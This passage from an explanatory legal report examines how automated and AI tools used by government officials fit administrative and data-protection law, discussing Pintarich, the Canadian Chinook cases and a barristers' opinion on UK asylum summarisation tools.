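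The main risk, as Michigan's automated fraud findings show, is that a right to object does little to protect people if poor notices keep them from appealing in time. German tax assessments are safer partly because they are mostly based on the taxpayer's own return, so the taxpayer can check the result against it. People accused of fraud based on information they have never seen cannot make that check.

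Full automation is therefore most defensible where the rule allows only one answer, the facts are reliable and the person affected can easily see an error. Even then, the random checks are essential, because people rarely object to errors in their favour and may not notice errors against them.

### Three tools under six rules

The table applies each rule to the same three tools. The first summarises a file and recommends nothing. The second reads the file and writes a complete refusal with reasons, which an official can edit. The third predicts how likely the claimant is to be ineligible, and the official sees the score before deciding. An official signs the decision in every case. The table assumes that each rule covers the agency. It also assumes that the case concerns a benefit, except in the German row, where it concerns tax. The answers are interpretations, as few courts have ruled on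 tools like these.

| Rule | File summary | Drafted refusal | Risk score | What follows if the rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after SCHUFA | Probably outside, unless it evaluates the person | Covered if officials draw strongly on it | Covered if officials draw strongly on it | Prohibited unless an exception applies, usually a law with safeguards |
| UK Article 22A | Probably outside, even if the official never opens the file | Covered if the official signs without real review | Covered if the official has no real influence, and profiling counts in assessing this | Safeguards, and tighter limits for sensitive data |
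| EU AI Act | Probably exempt as preparatory, unless it profiles | Covered if the tool chooses the result | Covered, because it profiles | High-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Canada's directive | Probably covered, because it assists judgment | Covered | Covered | Impact assessment and duties that depend on the level |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Covered if it is a principal basis | Covered if it is a principal basis | Covered if it is a principal basis | Testing, monitoring, oversight and appeals |
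| German tax code, section 155(4) | Not full automation | Not full automation | Not full automation | Authority to issue an assessment without an official |

The rules differ most in how they apply to the summary. If Brandt's official read nothing else, the summary was clearly a principal basis for the refusal under the American rule. It also met the requirement in Canada's directive that it assist the official's judgment. The European and British rules fit less well because they were written to cover an evaluation of the person or a conclusion about the case, and the summary contained neither.

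How the AI Act treats a drafted refusal can depend on the order of events. If the tool processes the file and produces the decision to refuse, it is evaluating eligibility. If an official has already decided and uses the tool only to improve the wording, the exemption for completed human work may apply. Tom Elsbury's hypothetical HMRC officer, who studies a claim and then types "reject with reasons", falls between these cases because the tool would supply reasons the officer had not written.

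The SCHUFA test and the British one can also lead to different results for the same office. Suppose officials read 1,000 files in full, compare each with the drafted refusal and change the result in 20. Under the British test, the officials were meaningfully involved in all 1,000 cases. A court applying SCHUFA might conclude that the draft played a determining role because the officials followed it 98% of the time. The officials could answer that they would have refused those claims anyway, but they would need decisions made without the draft to prove it.

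A risk score's legal status depends on the kind of case as well as on how officials use the score. Under the AI Act, a score for benefit claims is high-risk even if officials often ignore it, but a score that selects income-tax returns for audit is usually not high-risk, even if officials follow it closely.

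## What courts and lawyers say about who made the decision

An official who uses an AI tool must follow general administrative law, even if no statute on automated decisions covers the tool. These are the rules that courts apply to almost anything an official decides about a person. People usually enforce them through judicial review, in which a judge considers whether the official decided lawfully, not whether the result was right. A claimant who wins normally gets a new decision, which may be another refusal.

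### The duties and how a tool can lead to a breach

The details vary by country and type of case, but the main duties are similar across the common-law world.

| Duty | What the official must do | How a tool can lead to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The authorised person decides | Reach a conclusion, using a power that the law or a valid delegation gives them | A referee signs a drafted ruling without forming a view of the case |
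| Consider the relevant facts | Take into account everything material to the case | A summary omits Carol Brandt's text message, and the official reads nothing else |
| Keep an open mind | Be willing to depart from a policy or recommendation when the case calls for it | A template offers a few standard grounds for refusal, and the official picks the nearest one although none fits |
| Hear the person affected | Let them answer the important points against them | A summary lists a contradiction in an interview, and the official relies on it without asking the applicant about it |
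| Give reasons | Explain the result in a way that deals with the main evidence | A drafted letter gives reasons that the official never considered |

Lawyers call a failure to keep an open mind "fettering" discretion. Officials have no discretion to fetter if the law itself fixes the result, and Australia's health department makes this argument about its aged-care algorithm.

These breaches are harder to prove than they may appear from the table. Courts ordinarily presume that an official considered the evidence, and usually only people inside the agency know what the official read and thought. In an Australian tax case, the taxpayer lost because of the agency's evidence about what its officer had been thinking.

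### Pintarich and the letter nobody had decided to send

Joseph Pintarich filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 he owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel all of the interest. An officer, Ian Celantano, discussed the request with both men. Celantano then typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system produced and sent a letter that he had not read.

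In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, which it said included estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him it had issued the letter in error and refused to cancel most of the interest. About $318,000 depended on whether the letter counted as a decision. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest and could not decide the matter again.

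Pintarich lost by two judges to one in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority agreed with him that the natural meaning of the letter was that his payment would settle both the tax and the interest. But they held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had decided to give Pintarich time to pay, but he had reached no conclusion on the interest because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. There was therefore no decision to cancel the interest, despite the letter's wording.

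Justice Kerr, who dissented, would have asked whether the officer was following the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority to cancel the interest, was handling the request and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. He thought it would undermine administrative law if an agency could disown such a letter by pointing to what its officer had privately intended. He also thought the idea that decisions need human thought was quickly becoming outdated, since departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions.

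The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but expected such cases to be rare. They pointed out that an agency would usually need evidence that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion, and they noted that this letter did not expressly mention the request to cancel interest. Kerr doubted that such cases would stay rare as officials and automated systems came to depend on each other more.

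Kerr's approach is better for people who have to act on official letters. Mistaken letters would not necessarily be permanent, because an agency could still argue that its decision was legally invalid and make it again. The tax office chose not to argue this. The agency would have to justify undoing the decision, whereas the majority's approach lets it say that there was nothing to undo.

The majority's test could also help claimants in principle. If an official signs a drafted refusal without reaching any conclusion, the same reasoning suggests the refusal is not a decision. But the claimant would have to prove what the official was thinking, and in Pintarich's case that evidence came from the officer himself. Winning would also leave the claim undecided rather than granted.

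The ruling has limits. The majority said that their two-part test might not suit every legal question, and Pintarich had not challenged the findings about Celantano's state of mind. He also argued, but too late, that the letter was a contract, or a promise that the office had to honour because he had relied on it. In October 2018, Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

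The technology was different too. The tax office explained that its system did not let the officer customise the letter's text, Accountants Daily reported. An official with a copilot can usually read and edit a draft, so an agency would have more trouble claiming that the official who sent it had not intended its contents. Legislators can also settle in advance whose decision it is. Kerr cited an Australian statute on business names that treats a computer program's decision as the agency's own.

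### Chinook and the Canadian cases

Canada's immigration department, known as IRCC, uses a tool called Chinook to process applications to visit, study or work. It began as a Microsoft Excel tool that displays information from the department's main case system in a more convenient form. One module shows applicants' details, such as age and marital status, in columns, and officers can open the application materials alongside it. Another supplies prewritten reasons for refusal, which officers can adapt.

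IRCC says Chinook contains no decision-making algorithms, does not use AI to decide applications and makes no recommendations. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) adds that the tool does not make reviews less thorough. The description of the software is credible, but the claim about thoroughness is about how officers use it and would need separate evidence. A menu of refusal wording could make refusing someone quicker even though the menu recommends nothing.

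Applicants have challenged Chinook in the Federal Court several times. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) surveys five of the cases.

| Case | Permit | How Chinook came into it | What the court found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haghshenas (2023) | Work | The applicant argued that the decision came from AI | An officer had decided, so the use of AI was irrelevant |
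| Raja (2023) | Work | The applicant argued that faster processing made the assessment unfair | He had no evidence that Chinook caused the officer to miss anything important |
| Safarian (2023) | Study | It appeared to have supplied most of the officer's wording | The reasons were illogical, and the refusal could not stand |
| Khosravi (2023) | Study | The officer had used it to process the application | The officer had not adequately considered the applicant's study plan |
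| Mehrara (2024) | Study | The applicants wanted records of how the officer had used it | The reasons did not answer the evidence, but the applicants did not need the records |

An officer at the Canadian embassy in Turkey refused Haghshenas a work permit for entrepreneurs and self-employed people, according to the law firm Torkin Manes. Justice Brown agreed that the decision "had input assembled by artificial intelligence", in a passage quoted by the law blog BC Injury Law. But he held that this was irrelevant, because an officer had made the decision and the court's job was to judge whether it was fair and reasonable. He wrote that ruling otherwise "would elevate process over substance".

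The case is weak authority on how AI affects decisions. According to CILA, an association of Canadian immigration lawyers, nobody had explained to the court how Chinook worked, and the government had not rebutted the applicant's claims about it. This may be why the judge accepted that AI was involved, although IRCC says Chinook does not use AI to decide applications. His reasoning also establishes only that an officer made the decision, which would be equally true if the officer had adopted a tool's wording without reading the file. If the officer never read the applicant's evidence, the objection is about the substance of the decision as well as the process.

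In Raja's case, the Federal Court of Canada (2023) required applicants to show that the software led to a specific error, such as overlooking an important fact. A general objection to it was not enough.

The applicants in the other three cases won on a simpler argument, that the officer's reasons did not fit the evidence or basic logic. Justice Grammond, who heard both Safarian's case and Khosravi's, accepted that officers may use standard wording as long as the court can see that they considered the facts. In Khosravi's case he added that if a tool gives an officer a truncated view of an application, the decision may be unreasonable. This is the closest any of the five cases comes to the problem with Brandt's summary.

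Under this approach, an applicant doesn't have to prove what the tool did. If a similar court heard Brandt's case, she could point to her ninth answer and to a refusal that ignored it, even if she didn't know that a summary existed. But the approach works best when the tool's wording is crude. A standard paragraph about weak career plans looks wrong beside a detailed plan that contradicts it. If a language model's draft paraphrased the plan and gave a plausible reason for doubting it, a judge might conclude that the officer had considered the plan, even if the officer had read only the draft.

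### Asking for the records

Fatemah Mehrara, a 38-year-old self-employed woman from Iran, applied to study in Canada. The officer refused her application, not seeing why someone with a business to run would want to study and doubting that she would leave Canada afterwards. Mehrara had explained how the course followed from her education, work and business plans. The Federal Court of Canada (2024) set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained why these doubts outweighed her evidence.

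The officer's written reasons disclosed that Chinook had assisted with the file, so Mehrara and her fellow applicant asked for the officer's working notes, the underlying spreadsheet and any risk indicators, which are warnings that the department can attach to applications. Justice Battista held that the court could decide the case without them. He said working notes show an officer's thoughts, which are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to whether the written reasons are adequate. The spreadsheet mostly repeated information already in the main case system. The officer testified that she did not know what the risk indicators were, and the file showed that none had applied. But Battista warned that systematically deleting material generated by Chinook was not best practice.

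In Pintarich's case, by contrast, the officer's thoughts determined the outcome. That case was about whether a decision existed, while the other ruling, from a different country, was about whether the reasons for a decision were good enough. But a country that adopted both rulings would favour its agencies. An agency could call its own officer to testify that no decision had been made, while an applicant who suspected that an officer had merely adopted a tool's output would have trouble getting the notes that might prove it.

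In *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on Administrative Law Matters, the legal scholar Paul Daly draws a similar lesson from Mehrara's case. In his reading, the government must disclose more only if the reasons indicate that an officer used a tool and that this may have made the decision unfair or unreasonable. He knew of no Canadian case that had met this condition. He recommends that critics rely instead on access-to-information requests and changes in legislation.

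Without the records, lawyers have to infer what happened from indirect signs. Mario Bellissimo, an immigration lawyer, told Daily Hive about a refusal whose reasons had exactly the same timestamp as the processing of the application, and he questioned whether anyone had really reviewed it. IRCC replied that AI makes no final decisions and that its tools don't refuse applications or recommend refusing them. The matching timestamp is a reason to ask questions, but it may show only when an officer saved the text, not how long the officer had spent on the file.

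### The legal opinion on Britain's asylum tools

Three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, have applied the same duties to the Home Office's tools for summarising asylum interviews and searching country information. They signed their opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, on 22 February 2026. Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the tools, commissioned it to show organisations how they could question such systems in discussion or in court, according to *Legal Opinion*, a summary on the group's website. The opinion is legal advice, not a ruling, and the barristers relied on publicly available information.

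The barristers' arguments are mainly about what the official reads and what the applicant knows. From what they knew of the tools, they thought officials had neither handed over asylum decisions to software nor fettered their discretion, but they said this could change with how officials use the tools in practice.

Their argument about omitted facts starts from the rule that asylum officials must consider everything material, including the applicant's testimony and information about the country. They argue that the official must consider these facts personally, even if a tool has already processed them. An official who reads the whole transcript as well as the summary has met this duty. But if the official relies on the summary alone and it omits something relevant, there is a significant risk that the decision is unlawful. A decision could also be unlawful because the summary contained a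 material error.

The barristers argue that the Home Office had to investigate these risks before adopting the tools. In English law this is the "Tameside" duty, under which a public body must make reasonable enquiries before it decides. In their view, the department should have measured the tools' errors and their effect on the quality of decisions, tested for bias and considered alternatives. They suggest an index that lists, for example, the paragraphs where an applicant describes being tortured. An index could also miss a paragraph, but it would send the official to the applicant's own words.

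The barristers' argument about omitted facts has a weak point. They say they can find no clear guidance telling officials to consider all the source material, yet they quote a freedom-of-information answer in which the Home Office refers to a requirement to review the full transcript. The minister Alex Norris repeated that requirement to Parliament in April. A court would therefore probably accept that the requirement exists and ask whether officials follow it. The barristers doubt that they do, because the summaries are meant to save time, but this doesn't prove that officials skip the transcript.

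Their most ambitious argument is that fairness gives asylum applicants a right to know that the Home Office is using AI in their case and how, and to receive the summary of their interview so that they can correct it. They think the department's failure to tell applicants is likely to be unlawful. Applicants are well placed to spot mistakes in the summary, and an uncorrected mistake could contribute to sending them back to persecution.

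The Home Office said it would not inform applicants because the summary is an additional aid and does not replace reading the transcript. This argument has some force. Applicants or their lawyers can already obtain the transcript and the recording, and they can usually appeal to a tribunal. The department could also compare the summary to an official's private notes, which an applicant would not normally expect to correct. But an official who takes notes has read the material and chosen what to leave out, whereas one who relies on a generated summary may not have. The barristers argue for the right to be told by analogy with earlier disclosure cases, so a court would probably have to extend those cases to recognise the right.

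The barristers add that the summary is personal data, which people normally have a right to see and correct. Data protection law makes an exception where using those rights would be likely to prejudice immigration control, but they cannot see how showing people a summary of their own interview would do so.

The public sector equality duty requires British public bodies to consider how their policies may affect people of different races and sexes, and other protected groups. The opinion quotes Bridges (2020), a case about police use of facial recognition, in which the Court of Appeal explained that the duty concerns how a body reaches a decision rather than the result. The barristers say they cannot be satisfied that the Home Office has complied, because it has not published its equality assessment of the asylum tools.

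That conclusion is rightly cautious, because the department says it carried out an assessment before the pilots. The pilot offers a better basis for a challenge, because some groups in it were too small to test and the Home Office accepted that this would require continued monitoring. The barristers argue that the duty includes investigating possible discrimination and monitoring for it. If the department has not monitored those groups since the rollout, it would struggle to show that it had properly considered the effects on them.

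The barristers also consider Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bans torture and inhuman treatment and requires a rigorous assessment before a state sends someone to a country where they may be at risk. They think officials can use AI without breaching Article 3 if there are adequate safeguards and a person really makes the decision. But they doubt that the assessment is rigorous enough if the tools may lead officials to overlook facts and there are no adequate safeguards against this.

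The opinion predates the rollout of the summarisation tool, so its argument about errors relies on the pilot's failure rate. The higher rate reported since would strengthen that argument if a court accepted the sample as representative.

### Why few applicants can bring a case about a tool

Mehrara knew about Chinook because the officer's reasons mentioned it. Asylum applicants in Britain are not told when a tool has been used, and a well-written refusal may not reveal it. Someone who suspects a tool was used must still connect it to an error, which Raja could not do, and the Home Office holds the summary that might prove the connection.

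Requests for information usually take too long to help an applicant with a deadline for an appeal. In October 2025 the Open Rights Group, which specialises in such requests, asked the Home Office for technical details of the tools and the instructions it gives to officials. It received an answer in February 2026, after complaining to the Information Commissioner's Office, and the barristers found little of substance in it.

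Applicants can still challenge the error itself. An asylum applicant whose refusal ignores part of the interview can take the transcript to the tribunal, just as the Canadian students relied on their study plans. But a successful appeal corrects only that decision. If nobody finds out that a summary caused the mistake, the Home Office has no reason to check other cases where officials used the tool, and people who do not appeal get no remedy.

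A campaign group could instead challenge the policy of using the tool, which would not require proof of what happened in one person's file. In a similar case, the government amended an earlier version of the immigration exception in data protection law after the Open Rights Group and the3million brought a judicial review. A challenge to the asylum tools would still need good evidence of how often the summaries fail and whether officials notice, and the Home Office is best able to collect it.
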